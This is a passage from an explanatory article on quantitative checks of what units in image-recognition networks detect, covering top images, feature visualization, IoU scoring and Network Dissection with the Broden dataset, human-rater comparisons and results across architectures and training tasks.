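# Network Dissection and other quantitative checks on what neural network units appear to detect

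## Units, their pictures and the claims read from them

An image-recognition network is a long calculation that turns the pixel values of a photograph into scores for categories such as "school bus" or "kitchen". A training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the scores agree with the labels on a large collection of photographs. Because no engineer writes out the steps of the calculation, researchers have to find out afterwards what the intermediate steps compute.

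A popular way to study a network is to pick one of its intermediate quantities, called a unit, gather pictures that make it large, and name what the pictures have in common. If they all show lamps, the viewer concludes that the unit detects lamps. Such a conclusion, called a reading, takes seconds to make, but people are poor at judging by eye whether it is right. Since 2014, several research groups have therefore used counts instead of visual impressions. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built the best known of these checks, *Network Dissection*, which compares a unit's activity with regions of photographs that people have labeled. They objected that visualizations reduce a network to images "which themselves must be interpreted".

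### Units and activation maps

Most of these networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights. The network slides each filter over the image and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and (in most designs) sets negative totals to zero. The results form a grid called the filter's activation map, in which a large number at the upper left means that the filter's pattern occurs at the upper left of the image. The next layer's filters slide over all the maps from the previous layer, so the network can combine edges into textures and textures into parts of objects. Researchers call one filter with its map a channel.

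Much of this work relies on AlexNet, a network from 2012. Its first layer moves 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels across the image, four pixels at a time, and each filter produces a map of 55 by 55 values. The fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 channels, each with a map of 13 by 13 values. The layers after that are fully connected, and each of their neurons produces a single number for the whole image.

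One value in a late map depends on a large patch of the image, called its receptive field. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured the size of this patch in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They placed a small square over an image at about 5,000 positions, one at a time, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. In the last convolutional stage of a network for recognizing scenes, the architecture allows a patch 195 pixels wide, but the part that affected the activation was about 72 pixels wide on average. This is why researchers often show crops or masked images, which keep only the part that drove the unit.

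In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count as a unit any part of a network whose output for a given input is a single number, not only a channel. If a layer has 256 channels, their values at one position are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space, and any weighted sum of the channels is a direction in that space. Like a channel, a direction has a value for each image. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few active directions, also supplies units.

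### Top images and synthesized images

To find a unit's top images, a researcher runs a large collection of images through the network, records one number per image for the unit (for a channel, often the highest value in its map), ranks the images by that number and displays the highest-ranked ones. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, did this early on with about 10 million regions cut from images. They ranked the regions by one unit's activation, removed those that overlapped a higher-ranked one, and showed the rest from the top.

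Inspecting a unit's top images has limits that don't depend on the viewer's skill. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that a top image of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the bird or the branch excites the unit. The collection may also lack an image that would settle this. The usual display of nine top images may show only one of several kinds of things that excite the unit.

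Feature visualization does without the collection and builds an image from scratch. Write $a(x)$ for the unit's activation on image $x$. The task is then to find

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x a(x).$$

The search starts from random pixels. At each step, the computer works out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the activation, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it. This uses the same calculus as training, but changes the image while keeping the weights fixed.

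In this bare form, the search usually doesn't produce a recognizable picture. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates the "bell pepper" output of an AlexNet variant but looks like colored noise to a person. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and nothing in the objective keeps the search among them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suspect that part of the noise comes from layers that skip positions or pool neighboring values, because these leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they say that nobody fully understands the noise.

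The remedy is an image prior, a penalty $R(x)$ on images unlike photographs, so that the search maximizes $a(x) - R(x)$. With step sizes $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, each update becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

A simple $R$ penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. Other researchers blur the image slightly at every step, or randomly shift, rotate and rescale it so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The strongest prior is a second network, a generator trained to produce realistic images from a short code. The search then adjusts the code, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce.

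Olah and colleagues arrange the methods on a scale from no prior at all to plain search through a dataset. A stronger prior makes the picture more realistic, but it becomes unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the prior. Weakening the prior removes some accidental correlations (the branch under the bird) but makes the picture less like anything the network receives in practice. A feature visualization therefore always reflects both the unit and the researcher's choice of $R$, and later experiments raised further doubts about how far people can rely on such images.

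### Four claims in one picture

Nine crops of table lamps, or one synthesized lampshade, can suggest four different things about a unit and a concept $c$:

1. *Response*: the unit becomes strongly active when $c$ is present.
2. *Selectivity*: it becomes strongly active for little else.
3. *Natural part*: the unit is a piece into which it makes sense to divide the network, and not just one of countless equally good mixtures of the same layer's activations.
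4. *Use*: the network relies on the unit to handle $c$.

Each claim needs its own test. To test response, a researcher has to collect occurrences of $c$, including those far from the top of the ranking, and count how many excite the unit. For selectivity, the researcher has to search everything that excites the unit for cases without $c$. Testing the natural-part claim requires comparing the units with other ways of dividing up the layer. Bau and colleagues frame this as a choice between two hypotheses. Either interpretable concepts lie along most directions in a layer's activation space, so that single channels have no special standing, or training lines concepts up with the channels. To test use, the researcher has to switch the unit off, or force it on, and observe how the output changes.

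Oikarinen and colleagues give a compact way to see why no amount of looking at inputs can establish use. Split the network at the unit's layer. The first half turns an image $x$ into the unit's activation $a_k(x)$ and the activations of its neighbors $a_{\neg k}(x)$, and the second half, $g$, turns those into the output:

$$f(x) = g\big(a_k(x),\, a_{\neg k}(x)\big).$$

Response and selectivity concern how $a_k$ depends on $x$, whereas use concerns how $g$ depends on $a_k$. A unit could fire on every lamp and nothing else even though the later layers give it a weight of zero. Conversely, the network can depend on a unit to recognize lamps even though bicycle wheels also excite that unit.

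Researchers sometimes argue from one claim to another. Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. They took such failures of selectivity as a sign that neurons may not be the network's natural parts, and so may be the wrong pieces to study. The inference is reasonable as a hint, but it would not persuade someone who thinks that no other way of dividing the layer would do better.

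### Hits, false alarms and misses

Response and selectivity can both be put in numbers once there is a threshold above which the unit counts as strongly active. Take an invented collection of 1,000 images, of which 100 contain a lamp, and a unit that is strongly active on 60:

| | Lamp present | No lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Unit strongly active | 50 (hits) | 10 (false alarms) |
| Unit not strongly active | 50 (misses) | 890 |

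Precision is the share of the unit's strong activations that fall on the concept, here $50/60$, or 0.83. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit is strongly active, here $50/100$, or 0.50. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of cases where the unit is strongly active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true, here $50/(50+10+50)$, or 0.45. The same calculations work with pixels in place of images.

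The three numbers obey

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 1,$$

so IoU can never exceed the lower of the other two. A unit needs both to score well. None of the three uses the 890 images with neither lamp nor activity, and for good reason. A plain percentage of correct answers would give this unit 94%, and a dead unit that never fires would get 90%.

The names "precision" and "recall" can mislead anyone comparing papers, because not every paper assigns them the same way. The definitions above treat the concept label as the truth and the unit as a classifier for it. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activity as the truth and the concept as a prediction of it, which swaps precision and recall but leaves IoU unchanged. In their toy example, six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pets" unit fires on the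 dogs and the cat. If the unit is read as detecting "animal", every picture that excites it shows an animal, but only half the animal pictures excite it. The definitions above give a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, while the table in their paper gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

The example also shows which mistakes can go undetected when precision or recall is used alone. "Animal" is too broad a reading but has a precision of 1, while "dog" is too narrow but has a recall of 1, since both dogs excite the unit. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1.

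### Sixty images per unit

Counting of this sort began with Zhou and colleagues, who presented their 2014 preprint at the ICLR conference in 2015. They compared two networks that shared essentially the AlexNet design. One had learned to name objects from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The other had learned to name scenes, such as bedroom or art gallery, from 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories, without any object labels.

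For each unit, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace saw the 60 top images, masked to the region that drove the unit. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six groups that ran from simple elements and colors up to objects and whole scenes. As a check on attention, the researchers slipped in three images with strongly negative scores, and a worker had to reject these before submitting. The share of images that fitted the theme was the unit's precision. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%, and only those entered the tally of what kinds of theme each layer contains. (Later writers, among them Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, treat the 75% line as the definition of an object detector.)

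Units in the early layers mostly detected colors and simple elements, while those in the late layers mostly detected objects and scenes. Surprisingly, the scene network had more object units than the network trained on objects. Of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional stage, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, while 115 did not detect objects. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appears in them (0.54).

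All of this rests on a procedure that could find only false alarms, because the raters saw only images on which the unit was strongly active. Any misses would be among the images they did not see. In the invented lamp table, raters would have seen the top row and reported 0.83, and they would have reported the same score if the collection had held 5,000 more lamps that did not activate the unit. Much of the method's appeal is its low cost. As Oikarinen and colleagues observe, the labels of all the other images do not affect the score, so nobody has to pay for them.

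Gale and colleagues give a real case, using ImageNet's category labels instead of raters. Of the 60 images that most strongly activate one AlexNet unit, 59 show monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. Their collection has 1,241 monarch images, so recall at that threshold is about 5%. Recall is low partly because 60 images can't cover more than 5% of 1,241, however good the unit. The other monarch images are spread over the unit's whole activation range, and 72 of them produce no activation at all, which is more damaging to the claim that the unit detects monarchs.

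The second weakness is in the precision figure itself. The workers came up with each theme while looking at the same images on which it was then scored, and they could choose a theme broad enough to cover them. Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing an interpretation on images that were not used to produce it. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed both weaknesses. They matched the workers' themes by hand to the categories of SUN, a database with 8,220 fully labeled scene photographs, and scored units in the last convolutional stage by how well their active regions covered the labeled objects. Unlike precision, this test counts misses, and they report that many units did very well on it.

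A separate experiment tested which objects the scene network uses. The researchers deleted labeled objects from each photograph, one at a time, for as long as the network still classified the scene correctly. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, so the network clearly depends on beds, but deleting objects from images can't show which units are responsible for this dependence.

### Readings that could fail

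Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the problem starts before any counting, with interpretations too vague for any result to contradict. A striking picture makes people feel they understand the network whether or not it represents the network faithfully, and they advise more skepticism as that feeling gets stronger.

In their account, pictures of single neurons encourage three assumptions. The first is that the picture is representative of how the neuron behaves, and the response and selectivity claims both depend on this. The second is that the neuron is responsible for a clearly bounded share of the task, which merges the natural-part claim with the claim about use. The third is that the neuron's behavior is representative of the network's, which goes beyond all four claims because it generalizes from one unit to the whole network.

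An example from Ferenc Huszár challenges the assumption that the picture a unit responds to most strongly is representative of what it detects. In his example, a neuron responds to random static. A method that searches for the single best input may return a flat gray square, which is the average of all static but doesn't look like static. The optimization would have worked as designed, but anyone who treated the picture as representative would misunderstand what the neuron detects.

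They then improve a bad hypothesis in stages. The first version, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function, cannot be tested because nobody can say what it would mean for it to be false. The second, that such neurons exist, can be tested, but finding them means little without an estimate of how many would turn up by chance. A better version predicts that test accuracy will drop when someone removes the selective neurons. The strongest predicts that removing curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons were. They pair it with a rival hypothesis, that switching off a direction spread over many neurons will do more harm than switching off any single neuron. The strongest version therefore claims both that the network uses these neurons and that single neurons are its natural parts, and the results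 could contradict either claim.

Leavitt and Morcos regard pictures as a source of hypotheses and do not want researchers to stop looking at them. In an example from Olah and colleagues, one synthesized image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that a unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. They then synthesized several images under a rule that pushed the images to differ from one another. Some of these had no eyes, so the reading changed to fur. A photograph of a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur also activated the unit, which fits the new reading but would have been hard to explain under the old one.

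Even so, they judged by eye that "fur" was broadly correct and gave no number for it. To meet Leavitt and Morcos's standard, someone claiming that a unit detects lamps would choose an image collection and a threshold in advance. They would then predict, for instance, that at least half of the lamps in the collection push the unit over the threshold and that at least three quarters of the images over the threshold contain a lamp. A recall of 5% would refute that claim, whatever the top nine images look like.

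## How Network Dissection scores a unit against labeled pixels

To check the claim that a unit detects lamps, a researcher needs photographs in which somebody has marked every lamp. Network Dissection uses a collection of images labeled for about 1,200 concepts. It scores the unit against every concept and keeps the best match as the unit's label, so nobody has to interpret the unit first. The same score measures how well the label fits.

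### Broden

Bau and colleagues assembled the collection, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), from five existing datasets. ADE covers scenes, objects and parts. Pascal-Context adds more objects, Pascal-Part adds more parts, OpenSurfaces adds materials such as metal, and the Describable Textures Dataset adds textures such as "striped" and "cobwebbed". The color labels come from a program that gives every pixel one of eleven common color names, based on how people use those names. According to the slides for their talk, the collection has 63,305 images.

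| Category | Average images per concept | Number of concepts | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 491 | 584 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |
| Part | 854 | 234 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Color | 59,250 | 11 | Color-naming program |

The concept counts add up to 1,376, but the stated total is 1,197, and Bau and colleagues don't explain the difference. Some words may occur in more than one category and count only once in the total. "Skyscraper", for example, appears in their results both as an object and as a scene.

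Most labels outline a region pixel by pixel. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, so every pixel in a photograph of a street counts as "street", including the sky.

The five datasets used different names for the same things, so Bau and colleagues merged the labels until each concept corresponded to one English word. They combined synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and blocked 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They kept only concepts with at least 10 images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg" has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. Merging gives each concept more examples but loses detail. If a unit responded only to the front legs of cats, the closest concepts would be "cat" and "leg", and it would fit neither well.

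### From activation map to score

The procedure needs only a trained network and one pass of every Broden image through it. For unit $k$ and image $x$, the network produces an activation map $A_k(x)$. The computer pools the values $a_k$ from all positions in all images and sets a threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of them exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.$$

In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer (conv5), each unit is a channel with 169 values per image, or about 10.7 million values across Broden. About 53,500 of these, or 0.5%, exceed the unit's threshold. Each unit has its own threshold, so every unit counts as strongly active over the same share of the collection, regardless of how large its activations are.

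A map of 13 by 13 values is too coarse to compare with labels on single pixels. The computer enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which makes each new value a weighted average of the nearest old ones, and places each old value at the center of its receptive field. Call the enlarged map $S_k(x)$. The pixels where $S_k(x) \geq T_k$ form the unit's active region, $M_k(x)$. The pixels that carry the label $c$ form another region of the same image, $L_c(x)$. The unit's score for the concept is the overlap of the two regions:

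$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

where the bars mean a count of pixels. This treats the unit as if its job were segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of an image belong to a thing. Nobody trained it for that job, and nobody adjusts it before the test.

Network Dissection computes both sums over many images before dividing, so a lamp that fills a photograph affects the score more than several small lamps in the background.

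The sums leave out images that have no label of the same category as $c$. Photographs from the textures dataset, for example, have no object labels. Without this rule, a lamp unit's correct response to a lampshade in one of those photographs would count as a false alarm. But the rule also keeps real false alarms on the excluded images from lowering the score.

The procedure scores a unit against every concept and labels it with the one that has the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector of that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. To summarize a layer, they count its unique detectors, so ten units that all match "grass" add only one to the total. They report that using a different cutoff changes how many units qualify but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

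### What a score of 0.04 means

How low a cutoff of 0.04 is depends on how much of the image area the concept covers, though it looks very low on a scale that runs to 1. The figures in this part are calculated from the definitions, not taken from the papers' results.

Let $a$ be the share of counted pixels on which the unit is strongly active, $c$ the share that the concept covers, and $i$ the share where both hold. Then

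$$\text{IoU} = \frac{i}{a + c - i}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{i}{a}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{i}{c}.$$

Suppose that $a$ is 0.5% and the concept covers 5% of the pixels. Even if the unit's active region lies entirely within the concept, it covers only a tenth of the concept's pixels, so IoU can't exceed 0.10. If the active region is statistically independent of the concept, $i$ is $0.005 \times 0.05$, or 0.00025, and IoU is about 0.005. A score of 0.04 requires $i$ to be about 0.0021, which means a precision of 42% and a recall of 4%.

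| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Precision at IoU 0.04 | Recall at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.001 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.003 | 8% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.003 | 12% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 42% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 81% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.005 | 100% | 4% |

Units with the same score of 0.04 can therefore behave very differently. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, about four fifths of the strong activations of a unit at this cutoff fall on the concept. If the concept covers 0.5%, less than a tenth do. A unit can't reach the cutoff for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels or less than 0.02%.

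Every pixel has one of eleven color names, so an average color covers about 9% of the pixels, and a unit whose active pixels all had that color would score only about 0.055. This low maximum makes color labels less likely in every layer, including the early ones, where units do respond to color.

For the other categories, $a$ can change, because the 0.5% applies to the whole of Broden while the sums include only some of the images. A unit that responds to stripes may be strongly active on 2% of the pixels in the texture photographs, and a unit that responds to beds may be almost inactive there. If $a$ were 1%, the ceiling for a concept covering 5% would double to 0.20. An IoU alone therefore gives only a lower bound on a unit's precision and on its recall.

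A unit at the cutoff still scores about nine times the chance level for a concept that covers 5%, and about 16 times for one that covers 0.5%. The chance column somewhat understates how well a unit could score by luck, though, because the label is the best match among 1,197 concepts. A network with random, untrained weights is a fairer comparison. Bau and colleagues included an AlexNet of this kind, and it had the fewest unique detectors in their charts.

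### One layer, unit by unit

MIT CSAIL's results page *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the best label and score for each channel in conv5 of a scene-trained AlexNet. Of the 102 units that score at least 0.04, 53 match objects, 35 textures, eight scenes, three parts, two materials and one a color. Six are labeled "grass" and five "tree". The highest score in the layer is 0.19, for a unit labeled "car", and only 16 units reach 0.10.

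Many scores lie close to the cutoff. Twelve detectors have scores that round to 0.04, as do 16 units that fall just below the cutoff. One of those 16 is the only unit whose best label is "lamp", and a slightly lower cutoff would have classified it as a lamp detector. The scores fall gradually from 0.19 to 0.01, so the cutoff does not mark a clear division between detectors and other units.

The other threshold, the top 0.5% of activations, affects which label a unit gets. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied it from 0.25% to 4% in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer journal version of the work. At the strictest setting, fewer objects appeared among the labels. At looser settings, more units matched general concepts such as colors, textures and large regions. Two units that matched "painting" and "horse" at 0.5% both matched "brown" at a looser threshold.

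Zhou and colleagues take this as a reason to keep the threshold tight, since a tight threshold brings out what is particular to each unit. Part of the shift comes from how IoU is calculated. For a concept covering 10% of the pixels, a unit active on 0.5% of them can score at most 0.05, while a unit active on 4% can score up to 0.40. Loosening the threshold therefore favors broad concepts. But "brown" would not have overtaken "horse" unless the horse unit also responded to many brown things that are not horses. The label describes only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations, not what the rest have in common.

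### The check against human raters

Bau and colleagues tested whether people accept the labels, using the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places205, the scene photographs of the 2014 study. They compared the labels with descriptions that people had written for the same units in that study.

In the evaluation Zhou and colleagues describe, three people had each looked at a unit's top image patches, written a short phrase and stated how confident they were. The researchers took the most common phrase or, if all three differed, the one whose writer was most confident. Other raters judged whether this phrase was valid, and only units with a valid phrase counted as interpretable. For each interpretable unit, raters on Mechanical Turk saw a phrase and 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, and voted yes or no on whether the phrase described most of those regions.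 Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection. They were shown in random order, and the raters didn't know the source of each one.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Raters approved the human label | Raters approved the dissection label |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
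| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Dissection labels did worse than human labels in every layer, and the gap was widest in conv1. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden, whose colors and textures are good names for only a minority of the patterns that early units respond to. They call the conv5 labels comparable to human descriptions, although the gap there was still 20 percentage points.

Raters' approval of the conv5 labels varied by type. For the 23 texture units, they approved 39% of the dissection labels and 96% of the human ones. For the 114 object units, the figures were 75% and 90%. For the 21 scene units, they were 86% and 81%, but with so few units that difference could easily be chance. The texture result is troubling because 35 of the 102 detectors in MIT CSAIL's list have texture labels. If the rated network was similar, about a third of its detectors had labels of the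 type that raters rejected more often than not.

The test left out the 62 conv5 units for which people had found no valid description, so it doesn't measure how often Network Dissection labels a unit that makes no sense to people. But it did include units with weak matches. If the rated layer had about 100 detectors, more than 90 of the 194 units had no label above the cutoff of 0.04, and approval for detectors alone may well have been higher than 71%.

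The test also has the same limitation as the 2014 study. People saw only the images on which the unit was most active, so they could not notice images that contained the concept but did not activate the unit strongly. The votes therefore measure whether a dissection label agrees with what people would have concluded from those images. When the two disagree, the votes can't be used to determine which is right.

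### "Crosswalk" or "horizontal lines"

Bau and colleagues publish several such disagreements. Network Dissection labeled one conv4 unit in the scene-trained AlexNet "crosswalk", whereas people described it as responding to horizontal lines. It labeled another conv4 unit "chequered", which people described as "windows".

In the crosswalk case, the human description is broader than the Broden label. A crosswalk is a set of painted stripes, so a unit that responds to horizontal lines would also respond to many crosswalks. Broden has no "horizontal lines" concept. Its nearest textures, such as "lined" and "banded", don't specify a direction and occur only in photographs from the textures dataset. The best available match may therefore be something that happens to contain horizontal lines. The figure doesn't rule out that the unit is specific to crosswalks, but a researcher could check by showing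 it window blinds and staircases.

The disagreement over windows may also arise because the procedure scored "chequered" and "windowpane" on different images. Broden includes the object "windowpane", so "chequered" must have received a higher IoU. But street photographs have no texture labels and are left out of the "chequered" score, so the unit could be active on windows in hundreds of them without lowering that score. To decide between the readings, a researcher would need images that show chequered patterns without windows, such as tablecloths, and windows without chequered patterns, such as large undivided panes of glass.

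Bau and colleagues also show a conv1 unit labeled "sky" in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. People described it as "blue", and here they are almost certainly right, because a conv1 filter covers a patch only 11 pixels wide, too small to tell the sky from a blue wall. But if most of the unit's strongest activations in Broden fall on sky, "sky" can score higher than "blue", because the other blue things it misses lower its score for "blue". The concept and the simple pattern usually occur together in photographs, so an overlap score can't separate them.

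### When the right concept is missing

Network Dissection can only give a unit a label from Broden. Zhou and colleagues mention that a unit might reliably detect "the corner of a room" but not score well, because this concept is hard to name and Broden has no label for it. They also point to concepts narrower than Broden's. A unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools could at best match "chair", and it would score poorly because most of each chair lies outside its active region. Later researchers have tried larger vocabularies and combinations of concepts.

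The method also tests units one at a time, so it misses groups of units that represent a concept together. Even a good unit can score lower if it is not centered in its receptive field, because the enlarged map may then be a few pixels away from the object.

A low score is therefore hard to interpret. The unit may respond to several unrelated patterns, to one clear thing that Broden lacks, or to something so common that no unit could reach 0.04. A high score is better evidence, because a unit gets one only if its strong activations cover a good part of the concept and stay mostly within it. In a 152-layer ResNet, for example, the best unit for "train" had an IoU of 0.293, so at least 29% of its strong activations fell on trains and at least 29% of the train pixels activated it strongly.

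Even a good score doesn't show that a unit responds only to what its label names. Bau and colleagues list a unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, as a dog detector with an IoU of 0.152, but its top images include horses as well as dogs. A unit listed under "airplane", with an IoU of 0.144, responds to white oval shapes as well as jets.

### Comparing layers, designs and training tasks

The procedure runs without human raters, so Bau and colleagues could apply it to thousands of units and compare whole networks. For each network, they counted the unique detectors, mostly in the last convolutional layer. The newest design they compared, DenseNet, dates from 2017, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

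Network Dissection found differences between AlexNet's layers similar to those human raters had found in the 2014 study. Colors and textures dominated the labels in conv1 and conv2, and more objects and parts appeared by conv5. Networks trained on scenes again had more detectors than networks trained on objects. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. The 2014 raters could not see a unit's misses, and Network Dissection can only assign labels from a fixed vocabulary.

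Among designs, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that deeper networks allow more interpretable units. The ranking doesn't hold for every network. In their chart, the VGG network trained on ImageNet comes after all three GoogLeNets, so the training images could matter as much as the design.

Differences in layer size also make the networks harder to compare. ResNet's last convolutional layer has about 2,000 channels and AlexNet's has 256, so ResNet has many more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favor large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG ranked first. They still prefer the plain count because it measures how many different concepts a layer covers.

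Bau and colleagues varied layer width more directly in an experiment on AlexNet. They removed the fully connected layers, tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 channels, and trained the network on Places365, a collection of 1.6 million photographs in 365 scene categories. Its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than the standard network's, but it had many more unique detectors, so width accounts for some of the differences between designs. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 channels, did not add a significant number of unique detectors. The researchers could not tell whether AlexNet had reached the limit of the concepts it can separate or whether recognizing scenes requires no more concepts.

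The training task made a large difference to which detectors a network had. Bau and colleagues examined versions of AlexNet trained by self-supervision, in which the network learns without human labels by predicting one part of the data from another. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none came close to the networks trained on labeled scenes. A network trained to match video frames with sounds did have detectors for cars and heads, which make characteristic sounds. A network trained to add color to gray photographs had almost no color detectors, as expected, since it never receives color as input. Bau and colleagues hypothesize that units learn to represent the concepts a task requires. Zhou and colleagues later found many object detectors in a network trained to write captions for photographs, which is consistent with this hypothesis.

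The researchers also tracked the count during training. In AlexNet, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Some units changed labels, including two that matched "road" before they matched "car" and "airplane", but the layer as a whole didn't develop texture detectors before object detectors. Networks that started from different random weights ended with similar numbers of detectors. Without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations during training, lowered the count, a result Bau and colleagues connect to their experiments on rotated units.

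Some units also changed labels when Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. Of its 256 conv5 units, 139 kept their label. Most of the other 117 switched to something similar in shape (47 units), texture (31), color (18) or type of object (13). Only eight switched to something with no clear connection to what they had matched before. One unit went from white dogs to waterfalls. Seemingly unrelated labels like these can share a simple visual pattern, and the unit may have been responding mainly to that pattern both times.

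A network with more detectors can still perform worse than one with fewer. Bau and colleagues fed the output of each network's last convolutional layer to a simple classifier of human actions. Accuracy tended to rise with the network's number of unique object detectors. But the classifier was most accurate with the ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet trained on scenes.

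### Labels from a second network

Three years later, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) still measured overlap but replaced Broden's human labels with the output of a segmentation network. This is a program trained on the human labels of the ADE dataset to mark the objects, parts and materials in any photograph. Colors again came from a rule that assigns names to pixel values. The researchers could then score a classifier on scene photographs held back from its training, without needing people to label their pixels first.

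The list of concepts grew to 1,825, and much of the growth came from adding the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects in 335 classes as separate parts. A unit that responds to the upper half of an airplane can now get a suitable label, which Broden could not provide. The new list has no textures or scenes. This removes the texture labels that raters had often rejected, but it also leaves no names for any units that really do detect textures. The program labels every image for every concept, so the rule about leaving out images without labels is no longer necessary.

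They also raised the share of activations that count as strong from 0.5% to 1%, while keeping the cutoff at 0.04. This makes the test more lenient for common concepts. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU rises from 0.10 to 0.20, and the precision required at the cutoff falls from 42% to 23%. A concept can now cover up to 25% of the pixels and still reach the cutoff. Counts from the two versions are therefore not comparable. In the 512-channel last convolutional layer of a VGG network trained on Places365, Bau and colleagues found units for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colors. In MIT CSAIL's list for AlexNet, only one color passes. The two networks differ, but the higher maximum IoU for colors would let more of them pass even if the networks were the same.

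The segmentation program also makes mistakes. Its average IoU with human labels is 54.2% for materials, but only 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. These mistakes can lower a unit's score, as when the program misses a lamp that the unit correctly responds to, or raise it when the program and the unit make the same mistake. The program and the unit's network are both neural networks trained on photographs of scenes, so they may share mistakes, and the IoU doesn't measure how often they do.

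Researchers can now apply the method to any images that a segmentation program can label. Bau and colleagues applied it to a network that generates pictures of kitchens and churches, which people could not have labeled beforehand. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes how researchers adapted the method to the human brain, using Places365 photographs to label the responses of voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scan measures.

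Bau and colleagues checked one unit in the VGG network, unit 150, against labels made by people. The unit had an IoU of 0.09 with "airplane". They tested it on ImageNet, where two of the 1,000 categories are airplanes, and classified an image as an airplane whenever the unit's highest activation exceeded a fixed value. This gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplane images classified correctly and the share of other images classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%. The result confirms that the unit responds much more strongly to airplanes than to most other things, including in photographs unlike those in the scene collection.

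It is weaker evidence of selectivity. Suppose that 85.6% of airplane images pass and 85.6% of other images fail. Airplanes make up about 0.2% of ImageNet, so the 14.4% of other images that pass would far outnumber the airplane images, and only about one in 85 passing images would show an airplane.

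## Control experiments that rotate the units

A unit that matches "lamp" well may still be an arbitrary direction in its layer's activation space. If most other directions matched concepts equally well, there would be no special reason to treat single units as the network's natural parts. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this is the case, because random combinations of units looked as interpretable to them as the units themselves.

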